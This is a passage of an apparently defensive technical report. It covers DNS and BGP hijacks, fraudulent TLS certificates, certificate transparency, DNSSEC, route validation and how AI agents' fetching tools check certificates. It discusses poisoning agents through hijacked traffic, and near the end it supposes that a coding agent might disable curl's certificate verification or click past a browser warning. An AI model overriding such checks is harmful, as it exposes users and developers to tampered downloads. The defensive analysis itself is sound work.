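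The order of events is more worrying than the averages, because discovering the first hijack didn't prevent the third. Someone had evidently noticed a problem by the early hours of 26 September, when Let's Encrypt revoked the two .gh certificates. By then its .sl certificates had been in the public logs for most of a day, but they stayed valid until 1 October. The first of the four .as certificates appeared about 25 hours after the .gh revocations.

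These times don't measure how long visitors were in danger, because the attackers could use a certificate only while they were diverting traffic. The logs don't record whether they ever used one against anyone. Google also blocked the certificates in Chrome through a CRLSet, but software that ignores revocation may have kept accepting them after 1 October.

### Has anyone hijacked a network to poison an AI agent?

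None of the accounts of these hijacks mentions an AI agent among the victims, so they include no example of someone using a DNS or BGP hijack to feed poisoned content to an agent. Madory's history of major BGP incidents contains no such case either, but it ends in 2023, before tool-using agents became common.

This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. People noticed the MyEtherWallet attack partly because browsers showed a warning, and the other cryptocurrency thefts left victims with money missing. The espionage hijacks caused no warnings or missing money, and many went unnoticed for months or years. Someone who used a valid certificate to change a few lines in a page that only agents read might leave just as little trace. But hijackers have so far gone after money and passwords they could take directly. Anyone who wants to mislead an agent can do it far more easily by publishing a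 web page, as the makers of the fake documentation site did.

### The cases compared

None of the attackers is known to have broken TLS's encryption. The loss column gives what they are known to have taken.

| Case | Did the attackers have a valid certificate? | Did they need users to ignore a warning? | How long did it last? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyEtherWallet, 2018 | No, they signed their own | Yes | Almost 2 hours | About $150,000 |
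| Sea Turtle and DNSpionage, about 2017–2019 | Yes; Akiwate and colleagues found suspicious certificates for 40 of 41 hijacked domains, most of them tied to Sea Turtle | No | Usually under a day at a time, often repeated | Email passwords and other sensitive data |
| KLAYswap, February 2022 | Yes, from ZeroSSL | No | 2 to 3 hours | $1.9–2 million |
| Celer Bridge, August 2022 | Madory doesn't say | Unknown | About 2.5 hours, with gaps | About $235,000 |
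| .gh, .sl and .as, September 2026 | Yes, 12 for Google and YouTube names and reportedly 32 in all | No | Hijacks unknown; 34 hours to over 6 days from logging to revocation for the 12 | Unknown |

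## Does certificate transparency prevent the use of a fraudulent certificate?

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. One of them, dated 10 July, was valid for names ending in google.com, and someone used it to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. Investigators for the Dutch government identified about 300,000 of these users as the main target. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July but didn't tell the public. The public learned of the certificate only at the end of August, after Chrome rejected it because its key wasn't on the browser's built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's own sites. Most other domain owners had no such protection. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

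The Google certificate stayed secret for seven weeks because a CA could issue a certificate for anyone's domain without the owner seeing it. Certificate transparency (CT) responds to this problem by having CAs submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where anyone can look for certificates for their own domain. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the goal as detecting wrongly issued certificates, not directly preventing them.

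### How a certificate gets into a log

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes how a CA logs a certificate. The CA first sends several logs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate but which browsers won't accept. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which identifies the log and gives the time of submission. The log's signature also covers the certificate's contents, so nobody can move an SCT from one certificate to another. The CA usually embeds the SCTs in the final certificate, and the browser checks their signatures against its list of trusted logs.

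An SCT is only a promise by the log's operator to publish the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. The operator could break that promise or later delete an entry, so logs store their certificates in a Merkle tree, which lets outsiders check the operator's honesty without downloading the whole log.

### A log with eight certificates

A Merkle tree relies on a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint should be infeasible.

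Suppose a log holds eight certificates with the hashes *h1* to *h8*. The log hashes neighbouring pairs together to get *h12*, *h34*, *h56* and *h78*. It then hashes those in pairs to get *h1234* and *h5678*, and hashes these two to get a single value, the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

Someone wants proof that the third certificate is in the log. They have the certificate, so they can compute *h3*, but the operator has to supply three more hashes.

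| Step | The checker already has | The operator supplies | The checker computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *h3* | *h4* | *h34* = *H*(*h3*, *h4*) |
| 2 | *h34* | *h12* | *h1234* = *H*(*h12*, *h34*) |
| 3 | *h1234* | *h5678* | root = *H*(*h1234*, *h5678*) |

If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes.

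A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to. Suppose a checker saved the root, *H*(*h1234*, *h56*), when the log held six certificates. The log now holds eight, and the operator supplies *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*. The checker combines the first two hashes to get the old root, then all three to get the new one. If the operator had altered the second certificate in the meantime, *h1234* would have changed, and no set of hashes could produce both roots.

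A dishonest log operator can still issue an SCT and never add the certificate to the log, or show different versions of the tree to different people. Browsers could detect a missing certificate by asking for an inclusion proof, but Treitz found no browser that does. The request would slow the connection and reveal to the log operator which site the user is visiting.

Chrome checks whether Google knows the SCTs for only a small proportion of connections, according to Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's CT team in the mailing-list thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022). By default, the check does not reveal the exact SCT, and Chrome uploads the certificate only if something is missing. Chrome does not run these checks for users who turn off Safe Browsing.

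Treitz modelled CT in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within the model. In the model, basic CT could always identify whoever was responsible for a fraudulent certificate, but only if the log was honest. Adding Chrome's sampling-based auditing removed the need for that assumption. The assumption was still necessary with gossiping, a rival proposal in which participants compare the roots they have seen.

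### What browsers and CAs must do

If a browser requires signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), an attacker can't use a secret certificate on its users. Had browsers required them at the time, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to put his fraudulent Google certificate in public logs, or browsers would have rejected it.

Chrome requires signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency* site. If the SCTs are embedded in the certificate, Google's policy requires two for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for one that lasts longer. They must come from at least two log operators, so a CA that wanted to hide a certificate would need help from two operators. Firefox began enforcing CT on desktop with version 135, according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency in Firefox*.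 Treitz found that Safari, Edge and Brave enforce it too.

Certificate transparency checks stop connections. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes 16 CAs that mishandled recent changes to the logs and issued certificates that some or all mainstream browsers rejected.

For years, Chrome's rules allowed CAs to issue unlogged certificates, although browsers would reject them. DigiCert (2026), a large CA, says some customers wanted such certificates to keep internal or unannounced domain names private. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome has required the CAs it trusts to record every TLS precertificate and final certificate in at least one log. A CA that does not comply risks removal from Chrome's list of trusted roots, under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026).

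The new rule helps protect programs that don't check SCTs, because an honest CA will now log a certificate even if no browser will ever see it. But an intruder who has stolen a CA's signing key can leave a certificate out of the logs and use it against any program that trusts the CA and doesn't check SCTs. Such programs may include the tools that agents use. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* states that other applications may not use Chrome's list of logs to enforce CT. Chrome doesn't require CT for certificates issued under a root that the device's owner has added. Company gateways that inspect web traffic typically rely on such a root, so CT doesn't check their certificates.

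A fraudulent certificate works normally once it is logged. Someone who hijacks a domain and passes a CA's check, as the September 2026 hijackers did, receives the SCTs with the certificate because the CA routinely submits it to the logs. Protection then depends on someone noticing the log entry.

### Who notices

A monitor is a service that downloads new log entries and searches them for particular domain names. Domain owners can run their own, but *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) puts the volume at about 15 million new records a day in 2022. Because of that volume, most ordinary owners who monitor use someone else's service.

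A monitor also can't determine by itself whether a certificate is fraudulent, because nothing in a wrongly issued certificate proves that the domain's owner didn't request it. Someone who knows which certificates the owner requested has to check. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) contrasts this with the deletion of a log entry, where the mismatched roots are cryptographic proof of the log operator's misconduct.

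Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, accidentally tested how well this works. Between February 2024 and August 2025, it issued 12 certificates for the IP address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS resolver there. Some programs send their DNS queries to that resolver over TLS. An attacker who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, could have answered the queries of any such program that trusted Fina. The attacker could then have chosen which servers the program connected to.

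Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. Microsoft and an EU trust service provider included Fina in their lists of trusted roots, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not include it by default. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

All 12 certificates were in the public logs, but the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Fina had revoked five within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for 9 to 102 days, and three were still valid when the report appeared.

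Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it runs CT logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to new certificates. It blamed three failures of its own. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that named an IP address, it had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand without better filters, and it had not enabled alerts for some domains because they produced too many. Its staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September.

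Nearly all of the delay came before the mailing-list message, because nobody was looking for the certificates. Microsoft began blocking them about ten and a half hours after the message, and Fina had revoked the last of them within 20 hours.

Even this late discovery involved luck. Most DNS programs don't require SCTs, so the certificates would have worked in software that trusted Fina even if no one had logged them. Chrome's 2026 logging rule wouldn't have covered Fina either, because Chrome didn't trust Fina.

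### How complete are the monitors?

Sun and colleagues tested six monitors' search services for 52 days in early 2020. They queried nearly 4,000 randomly chosen domains and pooled the results, which gave them 964,050 different certificates. They counted how many of these each monitor had left out. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Monitor | Missing from at least one search | Never returned |
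|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate Spotter | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The first column makes some monitors look worse than they were. SSLMate's figure comes mostly from searches that failed with an error message, so a user would have known to try again. The results from Facebook and Entrust are more worrying. Facebook's service lost certificates when results ran to several pages, and Entrust's returned at most 5,000 results. Both faults mainly affect domains with many certificates, where an extra one is already hard to spot.

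The monitors also found some certificates late, although the logs usually published certificates within minutes. Google and SSLMate returned almost all of their late certificates within two days, while crt.sh took six days and Censys took 15.

An earlier study by an overlapping team, Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), also found large gaps, but Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, disputes its findings. In the mailing-list discussion *Reliability of Monitors* (Kimura, 2023), he wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of his service's results and had counted certificates that browsers would never accept. He said that when he asked for an example, they couldn't name one valid certificate his service had missed. Ayer has a product to defend, but his complaints are specific, and the later study supports his main point, since SSLMate eventually returned every certificate. That study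 doesn't support his broader view that there is no credible evidence of a serious problem with monitors. The figures are nearly seven years old, however, and Google has since suspended its monitor.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many domain owners monitor the logs, but indirect evidence suggests that many don't, or at least didn't until recently. Most victims of the espionage hijacks apparently learned of the certificates too late to have them revoked, if they learned of them at all. The Tor Project, which makes an anonymity browser, was among the organisations named on DigiNotar's fraudulent certificates. An undated ticket in its issue tracker, Tor Project's *monitor certificate transparency logs*, includes the words "we should probably start monitoring those".

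Outsiders may notice a new log entry before the domain's owner does. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes an experiment that used new domain names as bait. Outsiders looked up the names within minutes to hours of their appearance in the logs, and some also scanned the servers for open ports, probably in search of targets.

### Does detection come too late for an agent?

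A coding agent can fetch a page and run the command on it within seconds, which is too fast for even an excellent monitor to warn anyone. The log has to publish the entry, a person has to read the alert and get the certificate revoked, and then the revocation has to reach the agent's software. In the September 2026 hijacks, getting from log entry to revocation alone took more than a day, even in the fastest case. The objection is therefore correct for an agent that connects during a hijack, because CT doesn't help it.

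The case for CT rests on its effects before and after that connection. Publicity might deter people from obtaining fraudulent certificates, and there is decent evidence that it disciplines CAs. Treitz cites Symantec, once one of the largest CAs, whose improper certificates turned up in CT logs. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

The evidence that publicity deters attackers is much weaker. Anyone who requests a certificate for a Google domain should expect Google to see it, yet Google's *Certificate Blocklist* lists certificates for google.tg (Togo) and google.lk (Sri Lanka) that predate the 2026 hijacks. A thief who needs only two hours may not care about being discovered the next day. Spies who want to stay hidden for months have more to lose from discovery, although the Sea Turtle group evidently judged the risk acceptable.

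CT does more to limit later misuse. A certificate can outlast the hijack by months, and attackers sometimes return, as one did to the Kyrgyz foreign ministry's domain. Once a CA has revoked the first certificate and the agent's software has received the revocation, a returning attacker has to obtain another certificate, which will also appear in the logs. After the September hijacks, Google searched the logs for certificates issued to other organisations and blocked those in Chrome as well, which protected some owners who hadn't monitored the logs themselves.

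The logs can also help with the clean-up. If a library's maintainers discover a fraudulent certificate for their site, developers can use its date to decide which of their agents' downloads to re-examine. But the log entry doesn't show whether anyone used the certificate. Unmitigated Risk, a blog that commented on the Fina case, notes that nobody can determine afterwards what a certificate and its key were used for.

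## How much would DNSSEC, route validation and stricter certificate checks have stopped?

Certificate transparency helps only after a CA has issued a fraudulent certificate, but other controls act earlier. DNSSEC lets a resolver reject forged DNS answers, route validation lets a network reject false BGP announcements, and newer rules for CAs make it harder to get a certificate during a hijack.

### How a resolver checks a signed answer

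DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS records. Suppose the library's documentation is at docs.example.org and the maintainers have signed their domain. They keep a private key, publish the matching public key in DNS and attach a signature to every record, including the one with the server's address. A resolver that checks the address works down from the top of the DNS:

1. The resolver starts with the public key of the DNS root, which comes with its software.
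2. It asks the root's servers for the DS record of .org and checks the root's signature on it. A DS record contains the fingerprint of a key one level down, here the key of .org.
3. It fetches .org's public key, compares it with the fingerprint, and uses it to check .org's signature on the DS record for example.org.
4. That record contains the fingerprint of the maintainers' key. The resolver fetches the key, compares it, and uses it to check the signature on the address.

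If a signature or fingerprint is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. An attacker who sends the resolver a forged answer, or diverts traffic from the domain's DNS servers, can't produce the right signature. Signatures also expire, so an attacker can't replay an old answer forever.

DNSSEC is optional, so the resolver has to distinguish a domain that never used it from one whose signatures an attacker has stripped out. To do this, it queries the parent domain's servers. The servers for .org return either a DS record for example.org or a signed statement that none exists. If it gets the signed statement, the resolver accepts unsigned answers for the domain.

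DNSSEC's cryptography may also be a problem. Verisign moved .com, .net and .edu to signatures on the P-256 curve in late 2023. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, an attacker could compute .com's private key and forge the DS record of any .com domain.

### Changes made at the source

A valid DNSSEC signature proves that an answer matches what the zone published, but not that the domain's rightful owner wanted to publish it. Many DNS companies sign their customers' records automatically, so they also sign false records added by an intruder with a customer's password. An intruder at the registrar can replace the DS record with one that matches his own key, or delete it so that the domain looks unsigned. Akiwate and colleagues therefore describe the espionage hijacks as bypassing both TLS and DNSSEC.

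Douglas Montgomery of the US standards agency NIST pointed out on the NANOG list in 2019 that deleting a DS record doesn't immediately affect resolvers that have cached it. They stay protected until their copy expires. He conceded that DNSSEC doesn't prevent this kind of attack, and left readers to decide whether that makes DNSSEC irrelevant.

A recent case suggests that DNSSEC can still matter. On 17 April 2026, someone hijacked eth.limo, a cryptocurrency-related service, by changing which servers held its official DNS records. The domain was signed, and the attacker didn't have its key. *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* (Birge-Lee, 2026) reports that validating resolvers had stored the DS record and returned errors, while resolvers that don't validate sent people to the attacker's records. The errors also triggered alerts to eth.limo that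 its site was down, which exposed the attack.

### Stricter rules for certificate authorities

Birge-Lee raised the eth.limo case because of a rule he had drafted, which since March 2026 has required CAs to validate DNSSEC when they check who controls a domain. An attacker who forges DNS answers for a signed domain should now fail that check at every CA. Birge-Lee writes that before the rule, even a moderately determined attacker could easily have found a CA that didn't validate DNSSEC.

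Birge-Lee thinks the new rule probably limited the damage at eth.limo, since no CA issued a fraudulent certificate. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence that the attacker asked for one. He also doesn't mention whether the attacker deleted the DS record. If the attacker did, a CA whose resolver had no stored copy of the record would have treated eth.limo as unsigned, and the rule wouldn't have helped.

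The rule also covers CAA records, which list the CAs that a domain's owner allows to issue certificates for it. Every CA must look for this record before issuing. If the domain has none, the CA tries the next level up, as far as the top-level domain. In *Repeated SERVFAIL errors when Let's Encrypt looks up CAA for .net TLD*, a customer complains that Let's Encrypt refused certificates for deno.net because a lookup for .net itself had failed. The refusal inconvenienced the customer, but it was safer than issuing certificates without completing the check.

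A basic CAA record still lets an attacker apply to a CA on the list. Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* describes two additions that close much of this gap. One limits issuance to the owner's account at the CA, and the other limits which methods the CA may use to check control of the domain. An owner who signs the domain with DNSSEC and allows only DNS-based checks no longer depends on an unauthenticated web request. Let's Encrypt and Google's CA already support both additions, but other CAs may not until the rules require it.

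These rules don't protect an unsigned domain's DNS answers. The registrar Realtime Register told customers they could ignore DigiCert's 3 March 2026 switch to DNSSEC validation if they didn't use DNSSEC. It also advised those customers to make sure DNSSEC was off, because DigiCert had already run into validation errors during certificate requests.

A more ambitious proposal, DANE, would reduce reliance on CAs. A site's owner publishes a fingerprint of its TLS key in a signed DNS record, and visitors' software compares it with the key the server uses. Some mail servers do this, but the major browsers don't. *Cross-Layer Security* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues) treats identity checks based on signed DNS as a long-term goal. DANE would also give the companies that run the DNS more power, since anyone who could change a domain's signed records could approve a new key for it.

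### Were .gh, .sl and .as signed?

Sierra Leone's top-level domain, .sl, had no working DNSSEC. IANA's official entry, *sl*, marks it as "not secured using DNSSEC", although IANA last updated that entry in 2021. Kraushar (2025), in *Sierra Leone (.sl) TLD*, found that the zone had four keys and two signatures on most records, but the root had no DS record for it, so resolvers couldn't validate the signatures. The Internet Society classes this state as partial deployment. The signatures made DNS answers larger, which mainly helped attackers, who bounced the answers at other people's networks to overload those networks.

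Public listings show Ghana's .gh as unsigned too. *Managing Mission-Critical Domains and DNS* (Jeftovic, 2018) lists .as among the endings without DNSSEC, but American Samoa may have signed it since then.

At least in Ghana and Sierra Leone, a domain owner could not have used DNSSEC to block the September 2026 hijacks. Whether signed domain endings would have fared better depends on how far the intruders got. If they controlled only the servers that answer queries and the signing keys were stored elsewhere, validating resolvers and CAs would have rejected the altered records. But a registry typically signs whatever is in its database, so an intruder who can edit the database can replace a domain's DS record and have the registry sign the replacement. A CA would then find nothing wrong. Google's account of the attacks is consistent with either case.

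CAA fails along with DNSSEC in the worse case, because the CA finds the CAA record by following the same chain. Once an intruder has pointed google.com.gh at his own DNS servers, he can publish a CAA record that allows any CA, or leave the record out. The limits on accounts and checking methods are in the same record, so they disappear too. After the attacks, Google advised domain owners to publish restrictive CAA records. These help against weaker attackers, but they wouldn't have stopped someone with full control of the registry.

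Registries have had this trouble before. In *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, Cater (2017) noticed that Mozilla had blocked many certificates for names under .tg, Togo's top-level domain, including google.tg, with the comment "registry problems".

### The case against DNSSEC

Critics of DNSSEC argue that it breaks too often, that few people use it, and that TLS already does the job.

A DNSSEC mistake high in the chain can disable many domains whose owners did nothing wrong. Murphy, who covers the domain name industry, describes a 47-minute DNSSEC failure that affected Australia's .au, which has more than four million domains. People whose internet providers strictly enforced DNSSEC would have been unable to find those sites. An earlier error, in March 2022, disrupted thousands of .au domains for a few hours, and Murphy lists further failures in Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela.

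DNSSEC adoption is also low among individual domains and users' resolvers. All generic endings, such as .com and .org, have been signed since December 2020, according to ICANN (2020), which coordinates the domain name system. *Gabon, Georgia, and Papua New Guinea Country Code Domains Go Secure* (Ford, 2025) lists 168 country endings with working DNSSEC, seven that were signed but not fully set up, and 73 unsigned. But an owner has to sign each domain separately, and Verisign has reported that only about 4% of .com domains and 5% of .net domains are signed. As of 2023, google.com, amazon.com and microsoft.com were all unsigned. APNIC Labs, which tests resolvers through online advertisements, has in recent years put the share of users behind validating resolvers at roughly a third. If these figures were independent, DNSSEC would protect a random user visiting a random .com domain a little over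 1% of the time.

DNSSEC's defenders can reply that low adoption reflects default settings more than the protocol's value. More than half of the domains under .nl, .cz, .no and .se are signed. CircleID's *Registry Services* page summarises a study of 257 million domains in which adoption was concentrated among providers that turn signing on by default.

The claim that TLS makes DNSSEC redundant is the weakest of the three. An attacker who forges a DNS answer still needs a certificate, but CAs use DNS to decide who gets one. The new rule for CAs also makes the low number of validating resolvers less important, since a few dozen CAs now check signatures on everyone's behalf. Signing a domain looks worthwhile mainly because of these CA checks, provided the owner can run DNSSEC reliably.

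### Checking where a route begins

DNSSEC does not stop a hijacker who leaves the DNS alone and diverts traffic bound for the web server. Networks can defend against that with the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records about internet addresses. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a route origin authorisation (ROA), which lists the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest slice it may announce separately. Networks that perform route origin validation compare each BGP announcement with these records. An announcement can be valid, invalid, or "not found" if no ROA covers the addresses. These networks usually reject invalid announcements and accept the rest.

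A hijacker can pass this check by listing the authorised network as the origin, as the Celer Bridge attacker did, because a BGP announcement contains no proof that the origin sent it. Madory stresses that the check mainly limits accidents and can't by itself stop a determined attacker from forging the origin.

Amazon's own settings made the forgery much more effective. Its ROA allowed three Amazon networks to announce the whole block of about four million addresses, or any part of it down to 256 addresses. The attacker's announcement of 256 addresses was therefore valid, and routers preferred it to Amazon's larger one. If Amazon had authorised only the larger announcement it used, the attacker's would have been invalid, and Arelion, the carrier behind QuickhostUK, rejects invalid routes. The attacker could still have copied Amazon's larger announcement, but that false route would have had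 to compete with the real one. Cloudflare and Comcast keep their ROAs this strict, which means they must update a ROA whenever they change a route, and the update takes time to spread.

ROAs have covered more than half of the internet's IPv4 routes since May 2024, by NIST's count. They protect routes only when other networks reject invalid ones, and many networks still don't.

### Checking the path

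Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) adds a check on the links between networks. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, the larger networks it pays to carry its traffic. Amazon would not have listed QuickhostUK as a provider, so Arelion could have rejected the Celer route even though its origin looked right.

ASPA's lists don't include direct connections between networks that connect as equals, so a customer that receives a short route from its provider may be unable to tell a false link from a legitimate one. BGPsec, a 2017 standard, would have each network sign the routes it passes on. Birge-Lee and colleagues explain that this requires heavy computation for every update and that current routers don't support it.

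In July 2025, a hijacker got around the existing checks by deceiving people. The hijacker posed as a small Indonesian internet provider, using forged documents and a domain name similar to the provider's, and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect them. They then used that connection to announce addresses belonging to LACNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, and chose origins so that the routes would not count as invalid. The hijack came in three bursts of about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. LACNIC first learned of the problem from a user whose emails never arrived.

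The investigators initially suspected the Indonesian provider and later apologised to it. LACNIC blames the carrier for not checking who its customer was. It says ASPA would have made the attack far harder, which makes sense because the real Indonesian provider would not have put the carrier on its list. LACNIC is less clear about the damage, first saying that the false routes reached only a small part of the internet and later that they spread widely. It gives no sign that the attacker stole anything. LACNIC thought the short, irregular bursts looked like reconnaissance.

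ASPA is still at an early stage, and LACNIC only advises carriers to adopt the check as support becomes available. Even if every carrier adopted it, the weakness this attacker used would remain, because a carrier can still connect an impostor.

### Checking a domain from several places

A false route often reaches only part of the internet, particularly when it competes with a real route of the same size. Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) relies on this. The CA checks control of the domain from its main location and from other places on the internet, and refuses to issue the certificate if too many of those other places get a different result. *Cross-Layer Security* comes from the Princeton group that designed the method and worked with Let's Encrypt on its first large deployment.

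*How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, a 2023 study by the same group, estimated how much this helped at Let's Encrypt. For the median domain, a hijack would fail from 88% of possible attacking networks, compared with 76% if the CA checked from one place. This is a useful gain, but an attack could still work from the other 12%. The group also calculated that adding two more locations and requiring all locations to agree could raise the 88% figure above 99%.

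The CA/Browser Forum has since made MPIC compulsory. Since March 2025, CAs have had to check from at least two remote locations, and since September 2025 they have had to refuse a certificate when too many of those locations fail to confirm the result. The minimum rose to three locations in March 2026 and four in June, and it will rise to five on 15 December 2026.

MPIC and route validation complement each other. Birge-Lee and colleagues explain that a well-configured ROA is best at stopping hijacks that affect the whole internet, and that the attacks that evade it tend to be local ones, which MPIC can catch by checking from several places.

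### The recorded hijacks against these controls

The table below gives a judgement about each attack as the attackers carried it out. It assumes owners had configured each control strictly and that networks, resolvers and CAs all enforced it, which was far from true at the time. An attacker who met these defences might have tried another method.

| Case | DNSSEC | Route origin validation | ASPA | MPIC | CAA |
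|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyEtherWallet, 2018 | Would have stopped: the impostor DNS server couldn't sign its answers | Would have stopped: Amazon hadn't authorised eNet to announce its addresses | No effect: the false origin was the problem | No effect: the attackers signed their own certificate | No effect: same reason |
| Sea Turtle and DNSpionage, about 2017–2019 | Would have made harder: it blocked most of the attack on PCH, but intruders at a registrar can remove it | No effect: the attackers changed DNS records, not routes | No effect: same reason | No effect: every location would see the changed records | No effect: the attackers could change this record too |
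| KLAYswap, 2022 | No effect: the DNS answers were correct | Would have made harder: the route listed the right origin, so only a limit on slice size could catch it | Would have made harder: the link to Zayo was false, but some networks couldn't have ruled it out | Would have made harder: the false route had to fool several locations | Would have made harder: Kakao could have limited which CAs issued and how they checked |
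| Celer Bridge, 2022 | No effect: the attacker diverted traffic from the server's real address | Would have stopped: a strict ROA would have made the small slice invalid | Would have stopped: QuickhostUK wasn't Amazon's provider | No effect, probably: the false route spread worldwide | Would have made harder, if the attacker needed a new certificate |
| .gh, .sl and .as, 2026 | Would have made harder: it could work only if the intruders couldn't get false records signed | No effect: the attackers changed DNS records | No effect: same reason | No effect: every location would see the changed records | No effect: the attackers could change this record too |

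The routing controls work well against the thefts, but none of the five controls reliably stops an intruder at a registrar or registry. The best evidence of this limit is the September 2026 hijacks. By then the rules required CAs to check from at least four remote locations, look up CAA records and validate DNSSEC, yet the attackers still got their certificates, apparently without any CA breaking those rules. CircleID relays a report that some were wildcard certificates, which cover every name directly under a domain. CAs issue these only after a check that depends on control of the domain's DNS.

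## Do these protections reach the agent?

DNSSEC, CAA records and checks from several locations make it harder to obtain a fraudulent certificate. If an attacker gets one anyway, only the program connecting to the attacker's server can still reject it. Browser makers have spent years making their programs strict about certificates, but an agent often fetches pages with a simpler program, such as a Python or Node.js script or the command-line tool curl.

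### Browsers and simpler programs

The table compares Chrome with the default behaviour of these three tools.

| Check | Chrome | Python | Node.js | curl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the certificate lead to a trusted root and match the site's name? | Yes | Yes, in client mode | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have timestamps (SCTs) from CT logs? | Yes | No | No | Not with OpenSSL's defaults |
| Has the CA revoked it? | Partly, through CRLSets | No | No | Only in some builds, such as those using Windows' own TLS software |
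| Is the site on a built-in HTTPS-only list? | Yes | Not in 2017 | Not in 2017 | Not in 2017 |
| Has a browser maker blocked the certificate in an emergency? | Yes | No | No | No |

All three tools make the basic checks in the first row. According to curl's *TLS Certificate Verification*, curl verifies the certificate's signature and compares its name with the one in the web address. Python's *ssl* documentation describes the same checks in client mode, and *CVE-2026-84961*, an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, mentions them as Node.js's default. Many agents also reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an MCP client written in Python or JavaScript normally inherits these defaults.

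A developer can lose these checks by accident. Python's older, general-purpose TLS setting, discouraged since version 3.10, accepts almost any certificate unless the developer turns verification on. The flaw in the OSV entry affected undici, a Node.js library for web requests, which could silently discard an application's own, stricter certificate check. Another undici flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-9697* (2026), affected programs set up to trust only a company's own CA. If such a program connected through a certain type of proxy, it trusted Mozilla's whole list of CAs instead.

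The gaps in the next two rows come largely from OpenSSL, the encryption library used by Python, Node.js and often curl. OpenSSL's *ct* (2025) lists its CT checks as disabled by default, and according to Python's documentation, OpenSSL doesn't check revocation lists by default either. The operating system can fill part of this gap. Google tells developers that Apple's platforms automatically enforce CT on apps' TLS connections and that Android has built-in support from version 16. A program that brings its own copy of OpenSSL probably bypasses the system's checks, though curl can hand verification over to Apple's software if it was built with that option.

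Adding CT checks to a small program is harder than it looks. CT logs often open and close, so the program needs a list of trusted logs that somebody keeps up to date. *Expect-CT Lite*, a 2023 essay on the problem, quotes a developer who says that even Chrome and Safari stop checking SCTs after more than ten weeks without an update.

Some app developers used a library that borrowed Chrome's list of CT logs, and their apps broke when Google changed it. Google has now frozen the copies that these libraries download. As a last resort for apps that can't be updated, it is adding two imitation logs whose private keys anyone can download. Anyone can use those keys to make a certificate pass the CT check in such an app without logging it. An agent's developer who installed one of these libraries years ago may wrongly believe that the agent still enforces CT.

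*Expect-CT Lite* suggests a simpler check, in which a program rejects any certificate that contains no SCTs but doesn't verify the SCTs' signatures. The CA signs the whole certificate, so by including SCTs it in effect states that it logged the certificate. This check would work against someone who had tricked an honest CA into issuing an unlogged certificate, but a dishonest CA could insert fake SCTs. Chrome's 2026 logging rule has since removed much of the need for this check, at least for CAs that Chrome trusts.

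The last two rows were already a problem in 2017, when curl's author, Daniel Stenberg, wrote *Lesser HTTPS for non-browsers*. Browsers come with a list of sites they may contact only over HTTPS, so an old HTTP link to one of them never produces an unencrypted request. Other programs had no such list. Stenberg later added that Chrome's list can be downloaded, but a developer still has to build it in. He also complained that browser makers wrote their emergency blocks and special rules for particular CAs into the browser's code, where other programs could hardly copy them. The eMudhra emergency suggests that this hasn't changed much, since programs outside the browser had to wait for separate fixes.

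A CT check would not have protected an agent from the KLAYswap attack or the September 2026 registry hijacks, because the certificates came from CAs that log what they issue and would have passed. The lack of revocation and emergency blocks is more serious. Chrome blocked the September certificates, but a Python script with default settings would still accept them until they expire. If they have Let's Encrypt's usual 90-day lifetime, that will be between about 21 and 26 December 2026. To use one, the attackers would have to divert traffic again.

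An agent can also turn off or override the checks, so a program's defaults don't determine how well a particular agent is protected. curl has an option that skips verification, and a coding agent that writes its own commands could add it when a download fails. curl's documentation strongly advises against using the option. An agent that operates a real browser gets all the browser's checks, but it could click past a warning, as MyEtherWallet's visitors did.

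### Where the encrypted connection ends

Even a perfect certificate check covers only the fetching program's connection, and the machine at the other end often isn't the library maintainers' server.

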